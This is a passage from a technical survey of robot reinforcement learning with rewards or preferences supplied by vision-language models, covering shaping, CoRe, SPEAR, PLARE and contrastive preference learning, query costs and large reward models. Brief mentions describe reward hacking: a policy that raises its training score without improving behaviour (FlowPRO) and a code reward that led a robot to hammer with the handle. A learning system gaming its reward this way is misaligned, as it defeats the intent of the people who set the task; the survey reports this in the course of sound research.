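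So some of the benefit doesn't come from the labels. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping leads to more efficient exploration. This may be because it always slightly penalises staying in the same place, as in the example above, which makes untried behaviour look slightly better. The small gains on the drawer and door tasks may have the same cause. A comparison with random potentials would show how much the VLM adds.

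Five labels every 4,000 steps, or about 1,250 in a million steps, gave the worst results on all four Meta-World tasks. Results with 10, 20 and 40 labels were nearly the same as one another. If RL-VLM-F also uses more labels than it needs, ROVED's halving of the Gemini queries is less impressive than it looks.

The main limitation of VLM-PBRS is that it needs a true success signal. A simulator provides one automatically, but a real robot needs a sensor, a person or another model to recognise success. If a VLM does this, its errors, like the successes that GPT-5 missed in Wu and Gao's test, affect the reward that shaping is supposed to protect. The guarantee also ensures only that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, and a bad potential can still slow down the search for that policy.

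### Adding a learned correction to a written reward

CoRe, by Ni and colleagues, doesn't need a success signal at every step. It adds two rewards, each limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. GPT-4.1 mini writes the "formal" reward as code, using quantities such as the distance between a cube and a hole. A small network learns the "residual" reward from VLM preferences and is meant to capture what the code leaves out.

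For the residual reward, Gemini 2.0 Flash receives two segments, each shown as three images, along with pictures of the start and the goal. It picks the better segment and estimates the progress in every image. The network learns mainly from these preferences, but its loss also includes a penalty if its rewards within a segment are distributed very differently from the progress estimates. This helps the network assign credit to the right images.

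CoRe also uses the same preferences to choose the code for the formal reward. GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly proposes four versions, and CoRe keeps the one that agrees with the most labels. This avoids training a policy for each version, and it can catch code that rewards the wrong behaviour. In the hammering task, code chosen for task completion rather than agreement with the labels led the robot to hit the nail with the hammer's handle.

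Ni and colleagues tested each part separately on the same seven Meta-World tasks, with three runs each:

| Reward | Button pressing, % | Hammering, % | Peg insertion, % | Average of seven tasks, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, before selection by preferences | 17 | 34 | 50 | 53 |
| Formal, after four rounds of selection | 59 | 54 | 88 | 83 |
| Residual only | 9 | 49 | 36 | 59 |
| Both (CoRe) | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
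| RL-VLM-F | 0 | 73 | 15 | 57 |
| Hand-written dense reward | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

CoRe used 500 labels per task, a tenth as many as RL-VLM-F. Much of the improvement came from choosing better code, so the VLM's preferences were at least as useful for selecting a reward as for training one. On the three SoftGym tasks with cloth, rope and water, the residual reward alone did better than the code alone, perhaps because a cloth is hard to describe in a few variables.

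The labels were not especially accurate. Gemini gave no preference for a third of the pairs, and about 77% of its remaining answers were correct. Using a stronger VLM helped less than combining the two rewards. On the hammering task, switching to Gemini 3 Flash raised the success rate with the residual reward alone from 49% to 63%. The full method still reached 89% with labels from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

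The policies also worked on a real UR5 arm without further training. In 20 attempts per task, CoRe succeeded 90% of the time at opening a drawer, 70% at turning a dial and 80% at hammering, compared with 65%, 45% and 35% for RL-VLM-F. However, the robot needed printed markers on the objects to track their positions, and the formal reward also needs object positions during training.

CoRe has no guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. If the formal reward scores an open drawer 0.3 higher than a shut one, a residual reward that is wrong by more than 0.3 reverses the order, and the limits allow it to be wrong by as much as 1. The formal reward can also contain mistakes. The same VLM labels select the formal reward's code and train the residual reward, so a systematic error in those labels can affect both.

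## What the labels and the reward model cost

Learning a reward from VLM labels takes time and computation to query the VLM, fit the reward model, relabel stored experience, and find settings that work. Luu and colleagues argue that a separate reward model adds computation, "especially for large models", and makes reinforcement learning harder to tune. This is one reason they developed PLARE, which trains the policy directly on the labels. But in their experiments querying took much longer than training, and PLARE needs just as many queries.

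### How large are the reward models?

To support their point about large models, Luu and colleagues cite two papers, neither of which shows that reward models are expensive.

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) studied rewards that depend on the past. In one task, treasure earns a reward only if the agent has already collected a key, and the agent's position doesn't show whether it has. Their reward models use an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory is just two numbers, and in four of the five tasks the state is only a position on a flat map. However, the policy takes the LSTM's memory as part of its input, so, unusually for a reward model, the LSTM has to run at every step the agent takes.

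*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used a more elaborate network, built like the GPT language models. It processes the preceding steps as well as the current one, and learns how much each step should count in a comparison. Kim and colleagues fitted it to between 100 and 1,000 human comparisons per dataset, then trained policies offline with IQL. In mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, the policies scored 49 on average, compared with 20 when the reward model was a simple network that processes one step at a time. On robot-arm tasks, the average success rates were 75% and 73% respectively, a smaller gap than the usual spread between runs.

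This network reads a window of past steps to calculate each reward, so relabelling takes more compute. That matters less in offline learning, because each recorded step needs a reward only once. For robot arms, which most of the VLM experiments use, these results give little reason to use the extra compute.

The reward models in VLM methods are usually small. Wang and colleagues trained three copies of a four-layer convolutional network, a standard design for processing images, for the pole and the Meta-World tasks. They used three copies of ResNet-18, an older image network with about 11 million parameters, for the cloth, rope and water. The layer sizes Müller and Kudenko list for their small network imply about 98,000 parameters in the convolutional layers of each of its three copies. The smaller of their two VLMs has eight billion parameters, more than 20,000 times as many as all three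 copies together.

Fitting such networks takes little computation. For ERL-VLM, the rating method, Luu and colleagues collected 50 ratings every 5,000 steps on Meta-World, or one labelled image for every 100 stored. One pass through the labels therefore processes 1% as many images as relabelling the whole buffer. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it, so fitting takes less computation than relabelling unless it makes more than about 33 passes per session.

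### A measurement with and without a reward model

Luu and colleagues measured what PLARE saves on the simulated drawer task. They trained for 500,000 steps on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and compared PLARE with an offline version of RL-VLM-F. Both methods used the same 10,000 preference labels, which had taken about 10 hours to collect. The last two rows of the table add that querying time to the training time:

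| | RL-VLM-F, with a reward model | PLARE, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, millions | 1.42 | 0.28 |
| Training time, hours | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Querying and one training run, hours | 11.3 | 10.4 |
| Querying and 20 training runs, hours | 36 | 18 |

PLARE saves 8% of the total time for a single run and half of it for 20 runs on the same labels. Twenty runs is a reasonable number, since Luu and colleagues compared four settings of PLARE with four random seeds each, or 16 runs per task.

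The saving depends on reusing the labels. In offline learning, every run trains on the same dataset, so one set of labels is enough. A robot that gathers its own experience visits different states in each run and normally needs new labels. If each of 20 such runs took 10 hours of querying, saving 0.9 hours per run would again come to only 8%.

The reward model also probably doesn't account for most of the measured difference. The RL-VLM-F policies were trained with IQL, which uses networks that PLARE doesn't need. Standard IQL trains a policy, two networks that predict the return of an action, and one that predicts the return of a state. The reward model is a fifth network. Five networks of PLARE's size would have 1.40 million parameters, close to the 1.42 million in the table.

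Luu and colleagues don't break the figure down, but if this explanation is right, the reward model accounts for only about a quarter of the extra parameters. The rest are in the networks that predict returns, which IQL would need even with a perfect hand-written reward. The running time could split in different proportions, because the networks may not all train equally often. Timing IQL with a ready-made reward would show how much of the running time is due to the reward model.

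PLARE's saving is still real, since it avoids all these networks, but the table is poor evidence of how much computation a reward model needs. It could even understate that amount for other methods, because the reward model in this test took the simulator's numerical state as input. The original RL-VLM-F processes images, which takes more computation.

### Relabelling a growing buffer

ERL-VLM has a budget of 10,000 ratings, so at 50 per session it can hold 200 sessions in a million steps, with relabelling after each one. If the buffer keeps everything, the first session relabels 5,000 steps, the second 10,000, and the last a million. With K steps between sessions and S sessions, the total is

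relabelled steps = K × (1 + 2 + … + S) = K × S(S + 1)/2

For K = 5,000 and S = 200, the total is about 100 million. Training twice as long on the same schedule would roughly quadruple it.

If a large VLM were the reward model and took 0.1 seconds per image, relabelling about 100 million images would take 116 days. A small network that processed 10,000 images a second would finish in less than three hours. Both speeds are assumptions, but the difference between them is why these methods train a small network.

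The 116-day estimate is for a large model that keeps changing. A fixed model could score each new step only once, which would take about 28 hours for a million steps.

A smaller buffer also reduces relabelling. Müller and Kudenko kept only the latest 200,000 steps when they ran RL-VLM-F and their own method. On ERL-VLM's schedule, this would reduce the total to about 36 million relabelled steps, or 42 days for the hypothetical large VLM. They kept a million steps for the policies that used ordinary rewards. The difference is probably due to memory, because recomputing a learned image reward requires the image. A million uncompressed colour images at their resolution of 300 by 300 pixels take up 270 gigabytes, and 200,000 take up 54 gigabytes.

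Computing rewards only for the steps that the policy trains on would take more computation than relabelling the whole buffer. If SAC drew 512 stored steps after every robot step, a million steps of training would need 512 million rewards. Saving each reward until the next session would avoid the repeats, but it would save little computation compared with relabelling everything, because SAC would make about 2.6 million draws between sessions, enough to reach more than 90% of even a full buffer.

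### Which settings matter

Someone who sets up one of these methods has to choose at least the following:

| Setting | Values in use | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per session | Usually 20 to 100 | Five was too few for Müller and Kudenko; 10, 20 and 40 did about equally well |
| Steps between sessions | 500 to 10,000 | Collecting all the labels before training failed in Pong and NetHack |
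| Total query budget | 500 to 20,000 | Depends on the task and on which pairs the method selects |
| Segment length | Usually one image | Single images fail when the reward depends on movement |
| Loss function | Cross-entropy or mean absolute error | Large effect with ratings, little or none with comparisons |
| Number of grades | Two to four | Four was worst on both tasks tested; the best number varied |
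| Ensemble size | Three | Carried over from PEBBLE without a test |
| Learning rate | Usually 0.0003 | Shared by several methods without a test |

This list should probably also include the choice of pairs or images, which had a bigger effect than most of these settings when Katkuri and colleagues ranked images from different stages of the task.

The complaint about tuning has some basis, but mostly for rating methods, where both the loss and the number of grades made a clear difference. For comparison methods, Wang and colleagues used identical settings on all three of their Meta-World tasks. Across all seven of their tasks, they changed the network, the labelling schedule and the query budget, but kept the policy settings from PEBBLE. Luu and colleagues suspect that RL-VLM-F needed more tuning for offline learning, but they infer this from its low success rate there and did not test whether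 tuning would have raised it. Removing the reward model doesn't eliminate tuning either, since PLARE has a dropout rate that was chosen separately for each task.

When tuning is necessary, it can take much longer than a single training run. Trying three values for each of three settings, with three seeds per combination, takes 81 runs. In offline learning, at 1.3 hours per run, those runs would take about 105 hours, on top of the 10 hours of querying. If every run needed its own labels, the querying would take 810 hours.

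Tuning also requires a way to tell which policy is better. Müller and Kudenko tuned two of the policy's settings for Franka Kitchen using a hand-written dense reward, which a new task wouldn't have. One could instead hold back some of the labels and check how well the reward model predicts them. This is quick, but it measures agreement with the VLM, so it would miss any mistake the VLM makes consistently. The remaining option is to have a person watch the trained policies.

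### Making each query cheaper

Labelling 10,000 comparisons for PLARE took 10 hours, or about 3.6 seconds per label. Luu and colleagues used the two-stage prompt and showed three images per segment, or six per comparison. In their preliminary tests, a single image per segment was faster but showed too little of the robot's behaviour, while 30 images made queries much slower.

The monetary cost of the labels is the number of queries times the price per query. At an assumed 0.1 cents per comparison, 10,000 comparisons cost $10, and at 1 cent they cost $100. Either amount is small for one policy, but research requires training many. The budgets set by Wang and colleagues allow a total of up to 94,500 comparisons for one run on each of their seven tasks, or up to 472,500 for all five seeds. At the same assumed prices, that comes to between about $470 and $4,700, before any tests against other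 methods. GPT-4V's usage quota, rather than its price, limited the cloth task to 500 comparisons.

Using one prompt instead of two cuts the number of calls in half. The single prompt made most policies worse with Gemini-Pro, but it didn't reduce accuracy with the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A small VLM can run locally, which avoids both quotas and charges per call. Müller and Kudenko ran models with 8 and 16 billion parameters on a single 40-gigabyte data-centre graphics card. These were the smallest versions that reliably answered in the required format. An even smaller model might have needed a second call to extract the label, which would cancel some of the saving. The small models were less accurate, however, and the 16-billion-parameter model performed at chance on two of the four Meta-World tasks.

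The same team also used 20 labels per session, half the 40 in RL-VLM-F. Their method also has a true success signal, so a method that relies only on labels may need more of them.

Sending queries in parallel can also reduce waiting time without reducing computation. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed, so a method can send all its queries at once if the provider allows it. During online training, it can send only one session's queries at once, because the next session's images don't exist until the robot has practised with the updated reward.

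### Avoiding pairs that the VLM can't judge

Wu and colleagues ran RL-VLM-F with InternVL3-78B, an open VLM with 78 billion parameters. Each query took about 30 seconds, much longer than a query for PLARE. They collected 40 labels every 10,000 steps, so the queries alone would take about 33 hours in a run of a million steps. On the drawer task, the VLM abstained on more than half of the queries.

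They studied abstentions more closely by showing five open VLMs pairs of images from a single successful demonstration and varying how many frames apart the images were. The prompt encouraged cautious answers. The last column combines the two averages to estimate how many correct labels 100 queries would produce:

| Frames apart | Abstentions, % | Accuracy of the other answers, % | Correct labels per 100 queries |
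|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 76 | 62 | 15 |
| 6 to 10 | 71 | 85 | 25 |
| 11 to 20 | 67 | 97 | 32 |
| 21 to 30 | 48 | 99 | 51 |
| 31 or more | 28 | 99.7 | 71 |

The last two rows cover fewer tasks because some demonstrations were too short. Still, a query about two distant frames was almost five times as likely to produce a correct label as one about two adjacent frames. Accuracy near 100% is much higher than most published figures for VLM labels, but these conditions were easy because a later frame in a successful demonstration usually shows more progress. An untrained robot can move for 30 frames without achieving anything, so choosing frames far apart in time is not enough to ensure correct labels.

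Wu and colleagues' method, SPEAR, therefore learns which pairs the VLM is likely to answer. A small network receives visual features of the two images, partly from the VLM's own image encoder, and predicts the probability that the VLM will give a preference. It keeps training on the VLM's actual responses. SPEAR multiplies this probability by the information gain, an estimate of how much the answer would reduce the reward model's uncertainty:

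score = probability of an answer × information gain

Suppose one pair has an information gain of 0.6 but only a 20% chance of an answer, while another has an information gain of 0.3 and a 90% chance. The first scores 0.12 and the second 0.27, so SPEAR ranks the second higher, even though an answer about the first would be more informative. SPEAR also selects pairs that look different from one another, because the highest-scoring ones may be near-duplicates.

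On the drawer task, Wu and colleagues counted the queries that each method needed to reach a 30% success rate:

| | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,640 | 960 |
| Abstentions, % | 55.5 | 29.6 |
| Usable labels | 729 | 676 |
| Seconds per query | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Total hours | 13.6 | 9.1 |

SPEAR needed 41% fewer queries but only 7% fewer usable labels, so almost all of the saving came from avoiding abstentions rather than learning more from each answer. Training the predictor took nearly two minutes per session, about 46 minutes in total, which is small compared with the time saved on queries. The time totals match querying and predictor training alone, so they exclude policy training. SPEAR also needed about 240,000 simulator steps instead of 410,000.

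This task was favourable to SPEAR. RL-VLM-F ended at 34% success on the drawer, far below its results in other studies, probably in part because it received 40 labels every 10,000 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues collected 40 every 4,000. RL-VLM-F ended above 95% success on closing a drawer or a door, so better queries could improve those results only slightly.

Wu and colleagues also tested the selection rule by itself on drawer opening. To avoid the cost of querying a VLM, they replaced it with a program that imitated the abstentions and errors of the five models. By the end of training, the success rate was 14% with random selection, 21% with selection by information gain alone, 70% with selection of pairs that the labeller was likely to answer, and 81% with the two criteria combined. The last two results overlap, given spreads of 13 to 24 points, although the combination learned much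 faster. Information gain is a standard way to choose questions for people, but it did poorly here because a VLM often can't answer the pairs that would teach a reward model most.

The full SPEAR method combines better queries with a starting reward and extra exploration. Early in training, no selection rule can find informative pairs if the robot has never touched the drawer, so SPEAR starts with a rough reward that a VLM writes as code, using quantities such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. It switches to the learned reward when the policy stops improving on the rough one, then sometimes has the robot act randomly so that it keeps finding new situations. On six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR averaged 89% success, compared with 65% for RL-VLM-F and 63% for rewards written as code. Part of that lead comes from the starting reward and the extra exploration, which require some way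 of measuring distances between objects.

### The cost on a real robot

Wu and colleagues also ran SPEAR entirely on a physical robot, using one arm of a Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed research robot on wheels. Each attempt lasted 50 steps of about one second, followed by a five-second pause. After every ten attempts, Qwen3-VL-8B compared 20 pairs of images on a local workstation. Training took the following amounts of practice, with the hours and resets calculated from that schedule:

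| Task | Steps | Comparisons | Hours of practice | Resets by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 18,200 | 720 | 5.6 | 364 |
| Opening a window | 16,600 | 660 | 5.1 | 332 |
| Pushing a ball | 12,600 | 500 | 3.9 | 252 |

The hours leave out querying, training and the resets themselves. Wu and colleagues report when each policy converged rather than how often it succeeded. They also ran no competing method on the robot, so the test doesn't show how much SPEAR's query selection contributed. The test still shows that a small local VLM can supply enough labels for a robot to learn a simple task within a day or so. At one second per step, a million steps, a common number in simulation, would take almost 12 days of continuous movement on the robot.

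With so few comparisons, it is less clear that the VLM saves much human work. A person had to return the object to its starting position after every attempt, 364 times for the drawer. At the three to five seconds per label that Christiano and colleagues measured, that person could have made all 720 comparisons in 36 to 60 minutes. Automatic labels would save much more time if the robot could also reset the drawer itself.

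## Training the policy directly from the labels

PLARE uses contrastive preference learning (CPL), so it needs no reward model. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives CPL from a different assumption about why a labeller prefers one segment to another.

### From preferences to a policy

The reward models described so far are trained on the assumption that the labeller prefers the segment with the higher total reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when a drawer is open. If the gripper moves towards the handle in one segment and away from it in another, both segments total zero. The labeller should then have no preference, but most people would pick the first. Hejna and colleagues instead assume that the labeller prefers the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose actions are closer to optimal.

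They measure this with the advantage of an action a in a state s:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. V(s) is the expected return if it acts optimally from state s onwards. Moving towards the handle has a higher advantage than moving away. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the sum of the advantages in each segment replaces the sum of the rewards.

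Learning the advantages would still take an extra network. CPL avoids this with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which includes SAC's bonus for varied actions. In each state, such a policy maximises the average of

Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action and α sets the size of the bonus. The solution is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / exp(V(s)/α) = exp(A(s, a)/α)

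V(s) now includes the bonus, and it has exactly the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

A(s, a) = α ln π(a|s)

So the advantage of an action is just a constant times the log of its probability under the optimal policy. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

S = sum over the segment's steps of γᵗ α ln π(aₜ|sₜ)

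loss = −ln [exp(S₊) / (exp(S₊) + exp(λS₋))]

S₊ is the score of the preferred segment and S₋ is the score of the other. With λ = 1, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with log-probabilities in place of rewards. Training is supervised learning on recorded states, actions and labels, without predicted returns. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimal policy when given unlimited labels based on regret.

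### The discount and the two constants

Hejna and colleagues set the discount γ to 1, so all 64 steps of their segments count equally.

The constant α determines how strongly the policy must favour an action to explain a given preference. Suppose the segments are single actions from the same state, and the labeller prefers the first action three times out of four. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when

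α × ln(probability of the first / probability of the second) = ln 3

With α = 1, the first action should be three times as probable as the second. With α = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, it should be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as probable. Spread evenly over a 64-step segment, this 59,000-fold ratio is a factor of only about 1.19 per step.

The constant λ can be set to discourage actions that are absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three possible actions, where the labels compare only the first two and favour each equally often. When λ is 1, a policy that gives the actions probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the same loss as one that gives them 10%, 10% and 80%, so training could produce a robot that mostly takes the unrecorded third action. Setting λ below 1 breaks the tie in favour of the recorded actions.

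The effect of λ is easy to calculate for the robot policies, which output one recommended action. The negative squared distance between that action and the recorded one serves as the log-probability. Suppose that in some state the preferred segment moved the gripper at a speed of 0.4 and the other segment moved it at 0.2. With λ = 1, the loss keeps falling without limit as the policy's speed rises. With λ = 0, the loss is lowest at 0.4, so the policy simply copies the preferred action. With λ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, it is lowest at 0.6, so the policy goes beyond the preferred action, away from the worse one. With λ = 0.75, it is lowest at 1.0.

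Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with a reward model followed by IQL on six Meta-World tasks. CPL did better on five with 10,000 comparisons and the simulator's numerical state as input. With camera images the two were about equal on most tasks, though CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. The labels for these tasks suited CPL because a program computed them from the regret of each segment under an expert policy. Human labels for simulated walking and hopping robots gave mixed results. CPL scored 109 against 89 for the reward model with IQL on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed a fixed set of rules that had little to do with regret.

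### Applying it to a VLM's labels

Luu and colleagues took the recorded data from the CPL experiments and replaced the computed labels with Gemini's. PLARE draws two segments at random, and Gemini compares them using three images from each and RL-VLM-F's two-stage prompt, adapted to sequences. After 10,000 comparisons, PLARE discards the pairs labelled equal and trains the policy on the rest with the CPL loss. PLARE also uses dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, to keep the network from memorising wrong labels.

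Gemini is given three images and no actions, so its labels may not follow regret closely. Suppose one segment shows a robot letting a nearly open drawer slide back a little, and the second shows a skilful first pull on a shut drawer. The second has less regret, but a VLM that favours the more open drawer would pick the first, and CPL would then train the policy to copy the actions that let the drawer slide back. This may account for some of the 20% to 30% of labels that Gemini got wrong.

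The policies still improved considerably on the data. These are success rates over four runs, beside the share of recorded episodes that succeeded:

| Task | Recorded episodes, % | Copying the actions, % | RL-VLM-F, % | PLARE, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer opening | 60 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 84.9 |
| Door opening | 54 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| Sweeping | 42 | 49.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| Plate sliding | 34 | 39.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 |
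| Average | 48 | 51.9 | 61.7 | 70.0 |

With ground-truth labels, CPL averaged 78.3%, so PLARE closed more than two thirds of the gap between copying and CPL with perfect labels. Its lead over RL-VLM-F, which used the same labels, was less even across tasks. More than half of the total lead came from the drawer task, and there was no real difference on sweeping. On the other three tasks, PLARE led by about 5 points on average, with a spread of 5 to 10 points between runs.

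The scoring method also raises the reported results somewhat. Luu and colleagues followed the CPL experiments in reporting the highest point of the averaged learning curve, smoothed over eight checkpoints. Hejna and colleagues chose this measure partly because supervised methods such as CPL overfit easily. Using it assumes that someone can stop the training before overfitting happens. This is easy in a simulator, which can test every checkpoint, but with a real robot a person would have to watch hundreds of attempts.

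Luu and colleagues tested PLARE on a real Sawyer arm, with the tasks of picking up a banana and opening a drawer. They controlled the arm by keyboard to record 100 episodes, about 60% of them successful, and collected 1,000 comparisons. The policy used camera images and the arm's own position, so it didn't need the positions of objects. Rewards from CLIP similarity failed completely, RoboCLIP's were somewhat useful, and PLARE did best, ahead of RL-VLM-F. But each method had only ten trials per task, so even 9 successes against 6 would be weak evidence. If two methods were equally good, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 30% of the time.

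### Is the missing reward model the reason?

RL-VLM-F uses both a reward model and IQL's predicted returns, while PLARE uses neither. *VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that separates these two components. Its labeller is a scoring model built on CLIP's encoders and trained on random, half-finished and expert attempts at 45 Meta-World tasks. On five other tasks, its labels agreed with the simulator's 97% of the time. The paper compares three learning methods, each given 100 labels per task, with five runs each. One is inverse preference learning (IPL), which is designed to learn predicted returns directly from preferences (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023, *Inverse Preference Learning*).

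| Method | Reward model? | Predicted returns? | Average success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with IQL | Yes | Yes | 71.0 |
| IPL | No | Yes | 57.5 |
| CPL | No | No | 83.8 |

IPL also has no reward model and did worst of the three methods, so removing the reward model is not enough to improve results. CPL's success may be due more to avoiding predicted returns, though the methods differ in other ways too. But the reward model with IQL did slightly better than CPL on pressing a button (90% against 84%) and closing a drawer (65% against 58%).

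### How much tuning remains

PLARE has settings of its own, and Luu and colleagues measured how much two of them mattered:

| Version of PLARE | Average success, % |
|---|---|
| Equal labels kept, dropout 0.25 | 65.7 |
| Equal labels dropped, dropout 0.25 | 68.7 |
| Equal labels dropped, best dropout rate for each task | 70.0 |

About half of the 8-point lead over RL-VLM-F therefore came from settings that the team compared by measuring success on the test tasks. The best dropout rate was 0.4 for the drawer and the plate, and 0.25 for sweeping and the door. The choice is not critical, since even the worst single rate, 0.5, averaged 64.9%, above RL-VLM-F. But someone with a new task and no success signal couldn't compare rates this way to find the best one.

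Dropping equal labels helped on all four tasks. It helped most on the plate task, where Gemini had labelled over a third of the pairs equal. One reason may be that when the constant λ is below 1, training on an equal pair pulls the policy towards the actions in both segments, so the robot learns to imitate two equally bad attempts.

The remaining settings were CPL's defaults, which were not entirely neutral because Hejna and colleagues had tuned them with 10,000 comparisons on six tasks that include all four of PLARE's. They note that CPL generally worked with other values of α and λ, but that more tuning, particularly of λ, would have raised its success on the drawer task.

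The CPL experiments provide direct evidence that a reward model needs tuning, which Luu and colleagues only inferred from RL-VLM-F's low success. Hejna and colleagues found that the number of steps spent training the reward model was crucial. They tuned that number for two comparisons per segment, and the model fitted the door-opening labels almost perfectly. With 16 comparisons per segment and the same settings, the fit was worse, and policies trained on such reward models sometimes got worse as labels were added. CPL improved with more comparisons on every task except plate sliding. PLARE therefore needs less tuning than methods with a reward model, but it still needs some.

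### Large robot policies

PLARE's policy is tiny. Many newer robots use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. Nearly all the leading ones build on a pretrained VLM, according to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*. Researchers usually train such policies on preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models. Its score for a behaviour is

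β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the original policy)

where β regulates how far the policy may move from the original. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their approach in which both segments are one step long and start from the same state.

The closest match to PLARE's method is *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a model that predicts how a self-driving car should move. For each scene, the model proposed 12 paths, and a VLM picked the best one using camera images and a top-down drawing of each path. Each choice gave 11 pairs, with the chosen path as the winner in every pair. DPO training on these pairs raised a score based on human ratings by 12% and cut the average distance error by 10%. All 12 paths start from the same situation, which suits DPO better than random segments would. The results measure agreement with human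 preferences about paths and don't show how well a car drives.

For robot arms, *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of loss to whole attempts by OpenVLA, a policy with seven billion parameters. A VLM split each task into stages and marked key points on the objects, and a language model wrote cost functions for each stage, for example to penalise collisions. The method ranked attempts by combining these costs with a success signal and the policy's own probability of producing the attempt, rather than by asking a VLM which attempt was better. In simulation, the full ranking led to 43% success, compared with 37% without the costs and 34% without the success signal.

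On a real robot, GRAPE succeeded in 50% of trials across 30 tasks, compared with 32% for the policy before preference training. In a separate real-robot test with cost functions that emphasised safety, the collision rate fell from 53% to 30%. GRAPE doesn't learn a reward model, but it still scores the attempts, and ranking them correctly depends on the written cost functions and a reliable success signal.

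Direct training is harder for the many newer policies that generate actions by diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into a smooth movement over several steps. CPL and DPO both need the probability of an action, which is impractical to compute for these policies, as *Where Success Breaks* (2026) points out. Researchers have adapted DPO to such policies. *NORA-1.5* (2025) does so with preferences from a model that predicts future video and from recorded actions, rather than from a prompted VLM. *FlowPRO* (2026) reports that, even without a reward model, a plain adaptation suffers from reward hacking, in which the policy improves its training score without improving its behaviour, and adds a term to the loss to prevent this.

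*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another obstacle, which is that a robot's interactions are irreversible. A language model can give two answers to the same prompt, but a robot that has knocked over a cup can't try a different action from exactly the same state.

### What a policy can't replace

In theory, a policy trained with CPL contains a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that α ln π(a|s) is the advantage for some reward function, and that using it as a reward leads to the same optimal policy. This makes it circular as a training signal, because a second policy trained on it would end up like the first. It also can't measure progress, because it only compares actions within a state. The best action beside a shut drawer can score as high as the best action beside an open one. It also requires recorded actions, so it can't score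 a video of a different robot. A reward model that takes images can score such a video, though it may be wrong about behaviour unlike its training data.

This matters most when the robot has to practise. In SPEAR, Wu and colleagues use the reward model to score new behaviour and to help choose the next pairs. PLARE learns only from labelled segments of a fixed dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest an online version of CPL as future work. GRAPE already alternates between collecting attempts and training on them, but it needs new rankings for each round.

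A reward model is also easier to check. Wang and colleagues could diagnose the failure of raw VLM scores by plotting the learned reward along an expert demonstration. With PLARE, a user can check the VLM's labels or watch the finished policy, but has no learned reward to plot.

Direct training can also run short of labels because it uses only labelled segments. The human data had only 100 or 500 labels per dataset, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict which of two segments the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label the rest of the data for CPL. They therefore still trained a separate model on the preferences, although it judged whole segments and gave no reward for single steps.

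## Large reward models trained once for many tasks

A small reward model is useful for one task, so each new task needs new labels and training. Researchers can instead train one large reward model for many tasks by fine-tuning a VLM with billions of parameters on videos of many robots, with each video paired with a written instruction. The model can score a task it has never seen from a description alone, and its weights usually stay fixed while the policy learns.

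VLP, the labeller that Liu, Bai and colleagues trained on 45 Meta-World tasks, supplies preference labels for many tasks without a prompted VLM, but each task still needs its own reward model or policy. Three systems from 2026 output rewards directly. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model that grades a whole attempt. Robometer, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, estimates progress throughout an attempt and can also compare two attempts. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of reward separately, all from the same starting model. All three teams started from a version of Qwen3-VL.

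| | RoboReward | Robometer | Large Reward Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 or 8 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Input, besides the task | Video of one attempt | Eight images from each of one or two attempts | One image, or two for a comparison |
| Output | Grade from 1 to 5 for the final state | Progress and success at each image; which attempt is better | Progress from 0 to 1, success or failure, or which image is closer to the goal |
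| Training data | 45,072 graded examples | About a million recordings | Episodes from 24 datasets |
| Training target | The grade | Progress, success and preference together | One kind of reward per model |

### Teaching a model to recognise failure

Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because researchers record them to train policies by imitation. A reward model trained only on successes learns little about when to give a low reward.

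Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing videos of successful demonstrations with new instructions. They took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each part of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million from 22 kinds of robot, and gave each a grade of 5 for its original instruction. GPT-5 mini then describes what happens in a video and plans instructions that the video would satisfy less well. A small language model writes one for each grade from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "clean the pot on the stove" would get the lowest grade. An instruction to put the pepper on a shelf would get partial credit, because the robot did move the pepper.

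The team also cut successful videos short, which leaves the instruction correct but the task unfinished. They added real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score each attempt. The grades follow a fixed scale:

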